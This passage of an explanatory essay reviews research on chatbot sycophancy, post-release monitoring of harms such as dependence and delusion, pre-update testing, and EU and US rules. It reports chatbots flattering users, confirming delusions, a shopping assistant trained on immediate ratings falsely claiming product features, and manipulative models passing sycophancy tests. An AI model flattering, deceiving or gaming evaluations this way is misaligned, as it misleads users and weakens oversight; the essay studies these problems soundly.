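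They then recruited 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot, over eight rounds of messages. Chance decided which of two versions of GPT-4o each person got. Cheng, Lee and colleagues' 2025 preprint of the same title gives the instructions. One version had to treat the person's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other as the opposite. Afterwards, participants answered questions on seven-point scales:

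| Measure | Effect of the sycophantic version |
|---|---|
| Belief that they had been in the right | 25% higher |
| Willingness to apologise or put things right | 10% lower |
| Quality of the answers | 9% higher |
| Likelihood of using the chatbot again for similar questions | 13% higher |

The effects on judgement were larger in two further experiments, in which 1,605 people imagined themselves in a written dilemma and read a single reply. Participants also wrote to the other person in the dilemma, and 50% of those who had read a sycophantic reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the rest. Telling people that the reply came from an AI lowered their opinion of it but did not protect them from its influence.

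These experiments compared approval with condemnation. Nobody received a neutral answer, so we can't tell how much of the gap came from flattery and how much from a chatbot telling people they had behaved badly. Cheng and colleagues say they tried neutral replies, but readers often took them as approval.

In one of the five studies in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people each had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, without labels and in random order, then chose one to continue with. A second model had removed any validating language from the neutral chatbot's replies. The sycophantic chatbot was chosen by 54.6% of people, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who picked it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely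 than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

The main study lasted three weeks and began with 1,364 people. Some discussed personal dilemmas with a chatbot in 12 sessions, while a control group had none. By the end, people who used the sycophantic version felt almost as well understood by it as by the people in their lives. The gap was 0.13 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.56 for the neutral version. They also reported less satisfaction with their real social interactions, at 5.51 against 5.70, although they spent no less time with others.

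That difference is small, and satisfaction was an exploratory measure, which deserves less confidence than the study's main measures. Most of the feared effects did not appear. The sycophantic version had no detectable effect on participants' intellectual humility or on how well they felt other people understood them. Ibrahim and colleagues also chose topics where the user was considering something unwise and flattery was likely to matter most.

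Another possible harm is unwarranted confidence. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), people tried to discover a hidden rule with a chatbot's help. Suppose someone sees 2, 4, 6 and guesses that the rule is "even numbers". If the chatbot suggests only examples such as 8, 10, 12, they will all fit the rule and seem to confirm the guess, even if the real rule is "any increasing numbers". Replies from a popular chatbot on its default settings had much the same effect as this one-sided evidence, raising people's confidence without bringing them closer to the truth.

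### Evidence that people don't want more of it

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from economics. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave about 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much of a sum to share with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. For each decision, they were then randomly assigned to no chatbot, an ordinary one or one instructed to be more sycophantic.

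The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Yet people who leaned towards sharing the money and people who leaned towards keeping it ended up closer together. Across all the tasks, the gap between opposing groups was 0.22 standard deviations smaller than without a chatbot. Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had expected the gap to grow. Even the more sycophantic chatbot did not widen it compared with having no chatbot.

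People also found the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable. They were also less willing to use it again, though that result was only marginally significant. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing chatbots may already flatter users about as much as they like. They also propose that people expect some flattery and discount it, but still learn from the facts that come with it. In tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot made people somewhat more accurate.

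These results contradict the studies of personal advice less directly than they seem to. Dividing three dollars with a stranger doesn't threaten people's view of themselves as good friends or parents, and a chatbot can supply useful facts about investing more easily than about the other side of a family quarrel. Conlon and Schwardmann also compared an already agreeable chatbot with a more agreeable one, while Cheng and colleagues compared agreement with disapproval. People may want some validation but dislike too much, and the limit may depend on the subject. A provider can't assume that users will consistently prefer or reject flattery.

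### The case for giving people what they choose

User feedback often reveals faults that experts miss. OpenAI still describes thumbs ratings as useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. User complaints also exposed the problems with this update. The users who complained may have been unrepresentative, like the readers who answered the Gemini poll, but their evidence did not depend on how many of them there were, because anyone could read the answer about soggy cereal and see that it was bad. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found serious concern about ChatGPT's sycophancy in about 9.5% of the discussions it examined, including worries that the chatbot was encouraging people to cut themselves off from friends.

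Many people wanted the warmer GPT-4o, however. When OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in August 2025, users complained that it was colder and that they felt they had lost a friend. OpenAI had meant to retire GPT-4o then, but did not finally remove it from ChatGPT until 13 February 2026. GPT-4o was still the company's highest-scoring model for sycophancy, according to *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* (Silberling, 2026).

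Someone who is lonely, ill or awake at three in the morning may have good reasons to value a warm reply, and may know that a machine wrote it, so those complaints are not necessarily a symptom of the problem. Some OpenAI staff made a similar point in 2020 about Replika, an app for creating AI companions that used the company's technology. Colleagues warned of emotional manipulation, but these staff held that adults should be free to do as they wanted.

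Respect for autonomy also limits what a provider may do to protect users' interests. Sharma and colleagues argue that people have to discover their own values, so an AI that substitutes its judgement for theirs can disempower them even when it is meant to help. A chatbot trained to disapprove of its users' choices can disempower them in the same way.

This argument is strongest when people know what they are choosing. In *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill defended the freedom to make choices that harm only oneself. But he thought it acceptable to pull someone back from an unsafe bridge if there was no time to warn them, because that person does not want to fall into the river. Similarly, removing hidden flattery gives users what they asked for if they wanted a chatbot's honest opinion. Such users may not recognize the flattery themselves, since participants in the experiments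 by Cheng and colleagues often called the sycophantic version "objective" or "honest".

Someone who knows that a chatbot will take their side, and wants that, has a much better claim to that kind of answer. The provider then needs a further reason to refuse, such as a risk to other people or signs that the user is in crisis. The provider must also set a default for users who don't state a preference, and users can still ask for comfort if that default is honest.

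A provider's appeals to user autonomy deserve some suspicion because they often suit its business. Four employees said that in October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer model was not connecting with users. A memo attached to his message set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

### Tests that can block a release

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behaviour problems block a launch. One kind of sycophancy test asks the same factual question several times, each time with the user stating a different opinion, and checks whether the facts in the answer change. Another uses quarrels in which the user was plainly at fault, like those from Reddit.

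If a test included only such quarrels, a model that blamed every user would get full marks. Testing GPT-4 only on prime numbers had the same flaw. The test needs as many cases in which the user was right. It also needs a fixed standard. If OpenAI had only required each version to be no more sycophantic than the last, GG's successors could have been as sycophantic as GG.

Harm to a small group is harder to catch. The manipulative models that Williams and colleagues trained often did no worse than before on standard sycophancy tests. If 2% of test prompts come from vulnerable users and a model mistreats all of them, it can still pass 98% of the test. The provider therefore has to score those users separately, with enough prompts for a reliable result. Rewarding good behaviour in general may not be enough to prevent harm. Sharma and colleagues used one of Anthropic's reward models, trained to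 favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, to pick the best of up to 32 answers to each of 360 difficult prompts. This selection barely changed the share of answers that took over a user's judgement.

Users can help measure sycophancy if the provider asks them about it directly. In an experiment reported in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), people rated highly sycophantic chatbots 2.32 standard deviations higher on sycophancy than less sycophantic ones. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a random rating of a highly sycophantic chatbot would exceed a random rating of a less sycophantic one about 95% of the time. An A/B test could ask users whether the chatbot agreed too readily, although milder flattery would be harder to notice.

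### A veto for expert judgement

OpenAI also promised to block launches based on qualitative signals, even when A/B results look good. This policy would have stopped the launch of HH, and it requires little extra work because the testers already do the testing.

The argument for a veto rests heavily on one case, though, in which testers felt uneasy and were right. Nobody has published how often testers felt uneasy about versions that turned out well, and a team with an unlimited veto could block better versions because it disliked their tone. A provider could learn how far to trust its testers by having them write down before launch what they expect to go wrong, then checking how often they were right. A specific prediction, such as "it will praise bad business ideas", also gives the company something it can test the same day.

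OpenAI plans an optional "alpha" phase that would bring in outsiders before launch, perhaps including keen critics like those who found the fault in HH within days.

Outsiders can't easily check whether these promises have worked. Georgetown Law noted in July 2025 that OpenAI had published only general descriptions of its fixes and had not arranged independent verification.

### Ratings after the outcome

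In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested a version of this idea by training one shopping assistant on ratings given straight after a conversation and another on ratings given after the rater had seen a simulated outcome of the purchase. A language model supplied both sets of ratings.

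Then 200 people used the assistants to shop for products whose features they couldn't see. A customer might need a television with 8K resolution, for example, and have to ask whether a model had it. Participants rated the assistant, learned whether anything they had bought met their needs, and rated it again:

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
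| First rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Share of decisions regretted | 64% | 23% |

An A/B test that collected only the first rating would have shown almost no difference between the two assistants, even though the one trained on immediate ratings had learned to claim that products had features they lacked.

Delayed ratings suit shopping because buyers soon learn the truth about what they bought. In personal matters, the outcome may take years to appear, and someone who never apologised to a friend can't compare their life with the one in which they did. People who have adopted a false belief, like the users who still believed their conspiracy theories, may give the same high rating a month later. Delayed ratings can therefore reveal regret, but they miss harm that people never recognise. They also differ from counting who returns after a month,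 which could simply measure a stronger habit.

### Personalities that users choose

OpenAI now lets people choose a personality for ChatGPT, such as "candid", "quirky" or "friendly". This choice accommodates differences between users better than a single default can. Ibrahim and colleagues doubt that offering it will reduce sycophancy much, since most of their participants picked the sycophantic chatbot after trying the alternatives.

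A provider could let users choose a tone while keeping the substance of the advice the same. In one of the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, a friendlier style had no significant effect on whether people thought they were in the right, while the chatbot's verdict had a large one. In principle, a chatbot can be kind to someone and still tell them they owe their sister an apology, but it may be hard to train one to do both. Ibrahim and colleagues cite their earlier finding that training a model to be warmer can make it less accurate and more sycophantic, so a provider would have to run its sycophancy tests on every personality it offers.

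The labels may also have affected which chatbot people preferred. The participants who favoured the sycophantic chatbot knew it only as A, B or C, and had exchanged just three rounds of messages with each. Some of them might have chosen differently if the chatbots had been labelled "takes your side" and "tells you when it disagrees". A provider could test this by randomly assigning users to see either plain descriptions or letters. A choice based on a plain description would also be better evidence of what someone wants than a thumbs-up for a flattering answer.

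## How unintended effects on users are found

An unintended effect is a change in users' lives or behavior that nobody aimed for and that may not show up in test scores or ratings. A user might come to depend on a chatbot, become more distressed while talking to it, or lose a skill through lack of practice. A reader could see GPT-4o's flattery in a single answer, but dependence is harder to detect because every answer can look fine on its own.

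Preference tests are a poor way to find unintended effects on users. OpenAI developed "safety summaries" to help ChatGPT recognise risks that become clear only over time. In everyday chats, it found that users had no meaningful preference between responses with and without the summaries, so a company that added only features that users preferred would have left them out.

### Rare, slow and concentrated in a few people

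Suppose a harm affects 0.07% of users. A trial of 10,000 people will contain about seven of them. If a new version raises the share to 0.10%, a group of that size will contain about ten, and chance alone often produces a difference of three. The sample-size rule for A/B tests, using the average of the two rates, gives

n = 16 × 0.00085 × 0.99915 / 0.0003² ≈ 151,000

people in each group. ChatGPT has enough users for such a test, but many smaller products don't. The calculation also assumes that the provider can tell exactly who has been harmed.

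A week-long test misses effects that take longer than a week to appear, no matter how many people take part. Averages also hide effects concentrated in a few people. If one user in a thousand moved up 3 points on a five-point scale of dependence and nobody else changed, the average would rise by 0.003 points.

### Searching conversations for warning signs

A provider can look for signs of harm in what people write. In the spring of 2025, OpenAI's investigations team was searching for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not yet for self-harm or psychological distress. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company did not see how many disturbing conversations were taking place.

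By October, OpenAI had estimates, which it published in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025):

| Possible sign | Share of users in a given week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning, intent or thoughts | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

In the second row, the figure for users counts only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the figure for messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. Some people are counted in more than one row. If the same shares applied to the billion people who used ChatGPT each week in 2026, about 700,000 would show possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1.5 million would show heightened attachment.

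These are signs in text and not diagnoses, and they don't show that ChatGPT caused anything. They are also hard to count. Suppose a classifier is wrong about 1% of people, whether or not they have the condition. Applied to a million users, of whom 700 have it, the classifier gives these results:

| | Have the condition | Don't have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 693 | 9,993 | 10,686 |
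| Not flagged | 7 | 989,307 | 989,314 |
| Total | 700 | 999,300 | 1,000,000 |

Only 6.5% of the flagged users have the condition, and the share of users flagged is about 15 times the share who have it. Checking messages separately can inflate the flagged share further. If each message has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, someone who sends 50 messages a week has about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm that week, so people who send more messages are more likely to be wrongly flagged.

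An evaluator who knows the error rates can correct the total. If s is the share of real cases that the classifier flags and f the share of healthy users it flags by mistake, then

true share = (flagged share − f) / (s − f)

Here that gives (0.010686 − 0.01) / 0.98, or 0.07%. But a small error in f changes the result a lot. If the evaluator assumes f is 1% when it is really 0.95%, the estimate falls to 0.02%, and if it is really 1.05%, the estimate rises to 0.12%. The false alarms also make an A/B test much less sensitive. With this classifier, the test would need about 2 million users in each group to detect the rise from 0.07% to 0.10%.

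OpenAI acknowledges the problem and compares it to testing for a rare disease, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. To produce an estimate as low as 0.07%, its system must raise far fewer false alarms than the test in this example, or correct for them. But the announcement contains no error rates, so outsiders can't tell how far off the estimate might be.

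People can check flagged conversations, but there may be too many to read. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that can't keep up with the disturbing content among millions of messages.

OpenAI also reported that an update to GPT-5 had reduced responses that fell short of its standards by 65% to 80% in these areas. This figure measures ChatGPT's answers, not how users fared afterwards. The standard is partly a matter of opinion, since the clinicians who rated answers for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. OpenAI warns that later estimates may not be comparable because its definitions and methods will change. It could make them easier to compare by running the old classifier alongside the new one for a while, as with a frozen model in a blind comparison.

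### Reading conversations without human readers

A classifier finds only what its designers thought to define. Anthropic built a tool called Clio to find patterns that nobody had specified. *Clio* (2024) compares it to Google Trends, which shows what people search for without showing who searched. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how private information might leak from Clio's results, describes how the tool works:

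1. A language model summarises each conversation, leaving out personal details.
2. Software groups similar summaries into clusters.
3. Clio discards clusters that contain too few conversations or users.
4. A language model describes each remaining cluster, and another checks the description for personal details.

The third step protects privacy but can hide rare harms. Suppose it removes clusters with fewer than 50 conversations. In a sample of 50,000 conversations, a problem that affects 0.07% of them would appear about 35 times, so its cluster would be removed.

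Sharma and colleagues reduced this problem in their study of 1.5 million Claude conversations from December 2025 by classifying conversations first and clustering only the ones that raised concern. A small model screened out irrelevant conversations, and a larger one rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on several scales. Severe potential for distorting a user's view of reality appeared in 0.076% of conversations. This is close in size to OpenAI's figure for psychosis and mania, but OpenAI counted users who showed signs of illness, while Sharma and colleagues counted conversations in which Claude did something like confirm a delusion.

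Clustering also exposed a mistake in one of the classifiers. It was supposed to find people who treated Claude as an authority over them, for example by calling it "Master", but it also flagged people who made Claude call *them* master.

The classifiers' ratings fell within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time. That agreement is good enough for most purposes, but not for establishing how common severe cases are. If 1% of conversations were actually moderate and the classifier rated one in twenty of those as severe, these errors alone would make up 0.05% of all conversations, most of the reported figure. Sharma and colleagues advise against treating their results as precise.

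The differences between subjects are more reliable because they are large. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential to distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, compared with under 1% of those on software development, which made up about 40% of traffic. A provider looking for this kind of harm would learn more from a sample weighted towards personal subjects than from one that matched its traffic.

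Users' ratings would have been a misleading guide to potential harm. In a separate set of more than 500,000 rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for harm received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. Ratings fell well below average only where users had acted on Claude's words, or adopted its judgements, in ways that seemed to conflict with their own values.

The share of concerning conversations in this set rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025. Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 shortly before, but Sharma and colleagues do not attribute the rise to these models, partly because it took months. The mix of conversations that users rate may have changed. For example, if 5 of every 100 rated conversations are concerning and 40 are complaints about simple mistakes, better models that halve the complaints would leave 5 concerning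 conversations out of 80. The share would rise from 5% to 6.25% even though no more people are at risk.

The study's main limitation is that it examined each conversation in isolation. Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief appeared in 0.048% of conversations, but this is probably an underestimate because a user who regrets following Claude's advice may never return to say so.

### A month with ChatGPT

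Researchers can learn how users are doing by asking them. In late 2024, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab combined surveys with an analysis of conversations. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) describes 25 classifiers used to detect signs of emotion, such as ChatGPT calling a user "honey", in more than 3 million conversations. The researchers concentrated on heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode. Most of about 6,000 such users set off a given classifier rarely or never. The tenth who set it off most often did so regularly, and a few people did so in more than half of their conversations.

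A pop-up survey received 4,076 replies. Respondents who considered ChatGPT a friend set off the classifiers more often, which is some evidence that the classifiers work. However, this check covered only about 400 people, all of whom had chosen to answer the survey.

The team also ran a randomised trial, which Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. They asked participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to type, speak to a neutral voice or speak to a more engaging one, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked. These combinations made nine groups of about 109 people each.

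By the end of the study, participants were slightly less lonely on average but also socialised slightly less. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain both changes, because the study had no group without a chatbot.

People who used either voice were less lonely and less dependent than people who typed, after adjusting for how long they chatted. The adjustment weakens this comparison because participants averaged 4.35 minutes a day with text and 6.16 with the engaging voice. Someone who typed for six minutes a day was therefore keener than most of the text group, while someone who used the engaging voice for six minutes was typical of that group. Adjusting for time thus compares different kinds of people, which random assignment is meant to prevent.

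The trial was also too small to detect rare harms. At a rate of 0.07%, fewer than one case would be expected among the 981 people who completed it. The researchers had recruited 2,539 people, and anyone who had a crisis during the month may have been among the 1,558 who didn't finish.

### Why heavy users' loneliness doesn't show cause

People who spent more time with ChatGPT during the trial were lonelier at the end of it, socialised less and depended more on the chatbot. Heavy use may not have caused these differences, because participants chose how long to spend on ChatGPT, with averages ranging from 1 to 28 minutes a day. Researchers randomly assigned only how they used it and what they discussed.

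Lonely people may simply chat more. Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely each person was at the start, but that doesn't account for what happened to them during the month. Suppose ChatGPT has no effect on loneliness, and 100 of 1,000 participants go through a break-up in the second week. They start chatting for 20 minutes a day and end the month with a loneliness score of 3 out of 4, while the other 900 chat for 5 minutes a day and score 2.2. Adjusting for starting scores doesn't remove this difference, because the heavy users were no lonelier than anyone else when the trial began.

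Phang and colleagues found in OpenAI's own data that a few people's conversations became more emotional over time, but the company knew too little about those people's lives to tell whether ChatGPT or something else was responsible.

### Taking AI away

A study can show what AI use causes if it randomly assigns how much people use AI. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports such an experiment, run in the summer of 2026 with 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. The researchers assigned some participants to give up AI assistants for 14 days and the others for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 services and checked whether participants had sent ChatGPT messages from another device.

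Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group than in the one-day group. That would move a person from the middle of the group to about the 46th percentile for loneliness. The 14-day group also saw people in person more often, with no significant change in time spent working. Two weeks after the experiment, they were still less lonely than the one-day group. Zhao and colleagues found no significant effect on participants' emotional state or general well-being.

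Most participants had used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, and only 3.2% of the conversations Zhao and colleagues collected concerned relationships or personal reflection. Some said that when they went without it, they asked relatives for recipes or discussed ideas with colleagues. If using ChatGPT for such things makes people lonelier, a search for emotional language will miss the effect, because requests for recipes rarely contain any.

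Heavy users did not benefit more from stopping than lighter users did, which is a reason to doubt that heavy use explains the loneliness in the MIT trial. People who had held an account longer did benefit more. This may be because habits build up over years, or because early adopters differ from other people in ways unrelated to ChatGPT.

The evidence is stronger than the MIT trial's but not conclusive. With a p-value of 0.028, the true reduction in loneliness could be anywhere from about 0.01 to 0.19 standard deviations. Participants knew which group they were in and reported their own loneliness, so their expectations could have influenced their answers. About 14% of the 14-day group dropped out before the final survey, compared with 26% of the one-day group, though an analysis that adjusted for this difference gave similar results.

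Everyone in the study had also agreed to give up AI for $40 a week. The most dependent users, whom a provider most needs to know about, probably refused.

### Reports from users and doctors

Incident reports can reveal harms that nobody has thought to measure. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI's executives received emails in March 2025 from users describing strange conversations that felt like revelations to those users.

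Doctors' reports give more detail. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl whose parents took her to hospital with delusions and hallucinations. They had found thousands of messages between her and a chatbot, beginning three months earlier. When she asked about past lives, the chatbot's replies suggested that she had supernatural powers. But she also had a fever and had gone a week without sleep. A fever can be a sign of an illness that affects the mind, and lack of sleep can itself cause psychotic symptoms.

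*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties whose mania had a more obvious cause, drug use. The chatbot appeared to reinforce his delusions and contradict medical advice. Even if the drugs caused the whole episode, those answers were faults that a provider could correct.

*The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how patients use chatbots, concludes that such reports can suggest how a chatbot might worsen psychosis but can't establish that it does. They also don't show how often it happens. Suppose 25 people in 100,000 develop psychosis for the first time each year. Among a billion chatbot users, 250,000 would do so even if chatbots were harmless, and many of them would have been using one shortly beforehand.

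Hospital records can help estimate how common an unintended effect is because they include patients with no reported link to a chatbot. In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) reviewed the records of a large academic medical centre for this purpose. Dolan (2026) reports in *"AI psychosis" appears rare but real* that conversations with chatbots were associated with worsening psychotic symptoms in a small fraction of mental health patients, and that 61% of those cases involved a first episode of psychosis.

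The 61% is evidence that people in a first episode are more vulnerable only if it is higher than the share of first episodes among comparable patients with no link to a chatbot. Even then, first-episode patients tend to be young, so they may use chatbots more, and their doctors may be more likely to ask about chatbot use. A review of records can find only the cases that a doctor asked about and wrote down.

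A provider doesn't always need proof that its product causes harm before it acts. After the MIT trial, OpenAI's safety researchers suggested prompting people to take a break during very long sessions. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough, and the idea made no progress for months. Those colleagues were right to doubt that the trial had shown heavy use to be harmful. But a reminder is easy to add and withdraw, and OpenAI could have shown it to a random half of the users in long sessions to find out whether it helped.

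## Who tests after release and who sees the results

OpenAI could have tested break reminders because it controls ChatGPT and records how people use it. No outsider could have run that experiment. But a provider doesn't see everything, and it may have reasons not to look. Businesses that build on its models, outside researchers and public authorities also test AI systems after release, and each has a different view:

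| Tester | Can see | Usually can't see | Has reason to overlook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | Its own changes, all its traffic and, within privacy limits, conversations | What customers do with the answers | Faults that would delay a release, and harms that come with heavier use |
| Business building on the model | Its own customers, tasks and results | Changes around the model, and other businesses' problems | Failures in a product it has already sold |
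| Outside researcher | Answers to their own prompts, and conversations that people share | Live traffic and records of changes | Results too dull to publish, and faults at a company whose access they need |
| Public authority | Whatever companies must report or hand over | Most of what happens between reports | Problems outside its legal powers |

Suppose a bank builds a customer-service chatbot on a provider's model, and the chatbot starts to misstate overdraft fees. The provider has a record of a change it made to its servers the day before, but it doesn't know the bank's fees, so the conversations look normal to it. The bank receives the complaints but doesn't know about the server change. A researcher who tests the same model through the API gets good answers, because the fault appears only with the bank's long instructions. The regulator may hear about the problem months later, if at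 all. Together they have enough information to find the cause quickly, but none of them has all of it.

### Why they don't share what they know

Rao and colleagues, who sorted monitoring into six categories for NIST, also gathered obstacles to it from their workshops and the literature. One of the main obstacles is that information doesn't pass between firms. A developer often doesn't know how people use its model unless the business in between tracks that use and reports it. The business may be unable to report it, because its logs can contain personal data that it can't legally share without consent. Employers also lack information when staff use AI at work through their personal accounts.

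Outsiders can miss a fault entirely because they lack data. Rao and colleagues cite an exercise in which several teams tried to find a model's hidden objective. Success depended heavily on seeing samples of the training data, and the team without them failed.

Companies also have weak incentives to look for problems or report them. Workshop participants said that customers must want monitoring enough to pay for it, and that companies gain little by reporting incidents. Openness about training data can expose a company to lawsuits. Even willing researchers may wait months for permission to run a field study.

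Cost adds to this, especially for agents that work on long tasks and for checks that need a human reviewer. Some organisations can't hire people who know what to check, which one participant said leads to "blind spots and overconfidence". Rao and colleagues cite a similar concern that many US federal agencies lack the capacity to oversee algorithms.

There are also no agreed methods for monitoring AI systems after release. Participants didn't know which commercial monitoring tools anyone had assessed, or what to do when a tool found something odd. Public databases of AI incidents each use their own criteria. The lack of common methods makes the incentives worse, because a careful company can look worse than a careless one. Suppose one company checks 10,000 conversations and finds 20 faults, and another checks 500 and finds one. Both have a fault rate of 0.2%, but a newspaper may report only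 that the first had 20 times as many faults.

The participants were anonymous, and their remarks come from notes. The remarks are good evidence of what practitioners find difficult but don't show how common each difficulty is.

### Testing an update before accepting it

A business can avoid some of these problems by doing its own tests. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, propose that businesses treat a new model as software engineers treat any other new component, and adopt it only after it passes. Their proposal has three parts:

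1. A production contract lists what the model must do in this product, with a measurable threshold for each requirement.
2. A set of tests, grouped by risk, checks each requirement separately, running every prompt several times.
3. A compatibility gate compares each group's results with its threshold and blocks the update if any group falls short. Someone then reviews the failure, and may rewrite the prompts or switch to a fallback.

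Their example is an assistant that writes code for databases. It might have to pass more than 95% of its programming tests, return correctly formatted data every time and produce no security violations. Separate thresholds matter because a single average could rise while the formatting got worse.

Chishti and colleagues tried the idea by hand on seven Claude models, running each of 25 prompts three to five times. Results were fairly stable for tasks involving logins and databases but varied more for tasks with strict formats. One model wrote JavaScript instead of Python, and another wrapped its output in extra data. The trial shows that a small team can write such tests and learn something from them. It is weak evidence about updates, because many of the comparisons were between models of different sizes, which would be expected to behave differently anyway.

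They also found that a database function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next, and suggest that Anthropic had changed something without announcing it. Chance is at least as likely, since other prompts also passed on some runs and failed on others.

Chance also makes the thresholds hard to set, as Chishti and colleagues acknowledge. If the business ran 100 programming tests, a model with a true pass rate of 97% would still miss a "more than 95%" threshold about 18% of the time. Wrongly passing a model is more dangerous. A model that writes insecure code 2% of the time has a 60% chance of getting through 25 security tests without a violation. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%, the business would need to run about 300 tests without a violation.

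A gate works only if the business can keep the old version while it tests the new one, which snapshots make possible. The March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 had different dated names, so a developer could have tested the June version and stayed with the March one. Chishti and colleagues nevertheless cite the fall in directly usable code between them as a change that came without a new version.

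The provider's version policy can rule this out:

- If the provider offers only a name that moves to each new release, the business gets the update whether or not it passes. Advance notice helps only if the new model is already available to test under another name.
- If the provider retires the old snapshot, the gate can delay the update but not refuse it. After that date the business has to accept the new model or find another supplier.
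- If the provider changes the routing or sampling around a snapshot, there is no new version to block. The business can run its tests daily and switch to a fallback when they fail, but some of its customers will already have received the bad answers.

People who use a chatbot through the provider's own app usually have no gate at all.

### What the law requires in December 2026

The EU's AI Act places its main monitoring duty on providers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. According to the current text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72*, these providers must collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime so that they can judge whether it still meets the Act's requirements, such as those on accuracy and human oversight. Where relevant, they must also examine how it interacts with other AI systems. They must write a monitoring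 plan and include it in the system's technical documentation, but Article 72 doesn't require them to publish the plan or the results.

The starting date is less clear. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed the rules that define high-risk systems and set their requirements. These rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. The amendment did not postpone Article 72, which is in a different chapter and falls under the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation, therefore treats monitoring as a duty already in force for AI in regulated products. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, however, lists the high-risk rules only under 2027 and 2028.

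The Commission's reading is more practical, because a provider can't measure compliance with requirements that don't apply yet. The technical standards are also late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans, with a voluntary template.

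Systems already on the market when the high-risk rules begin are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The exemption leaves a gap in monitoring, because a system can degrade even if its design never changes.

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* covers models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Its safety chapter, drafted by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), concerns only the most advanced models and only "systemic" risks, which are large-scale dangers such as help with biological weapons. Companies that sign it agree to assess these risks continuously by running lighter tests at chosen trigger points, such as at set intervals or when access widens, monitoring the model after release and taking account of serious incidents. If any of this raises concern, they test more thoroughly. They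 report to the EU's AI Office, which also receives an unredacted copy of each company's safety framework.

The chapter applies to models rather than finished products, but signatories recognise that their assessments should consider the software around a model where its effects are foreseeable. The code is voluntary, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that a company can withdraw at any time. The company would still be bound by the Act's duties, which the Commission has been able to enforce since August 2026.

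When a company builds a product on its own AI model, the AI Office can now inspect the company's offices, fine it, and order it to provide access to the product. The Office must publish its decisions against companies, including the penalties, but it doesn't have to publish the test results behind them.

US rules depend on who uses the AI and for what. In an April 2025 memorandum, M-25-21, the White House budget office told federal agencies to monitor "high-impact" uses of AI for falls in performance and harmful effects. In these uses, AI is a main basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. The public gets an inventory that lists how agencies use AI but does not record how well it works.

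Medical device manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have contributed to, along with malfunctions that could cause them. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes many of these reports. It can also approve a plan for future changes to a device's AI, including how the manufacturer will test each one. This resembles a compatibility gate, except that the regulator reviews the planned tests before the manufacturer makes the change. A general chatbot that merely answers health questions is not usually a medical device.

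| Rule | What it requires someone to measure | Who receives the information |
|---|---|---|
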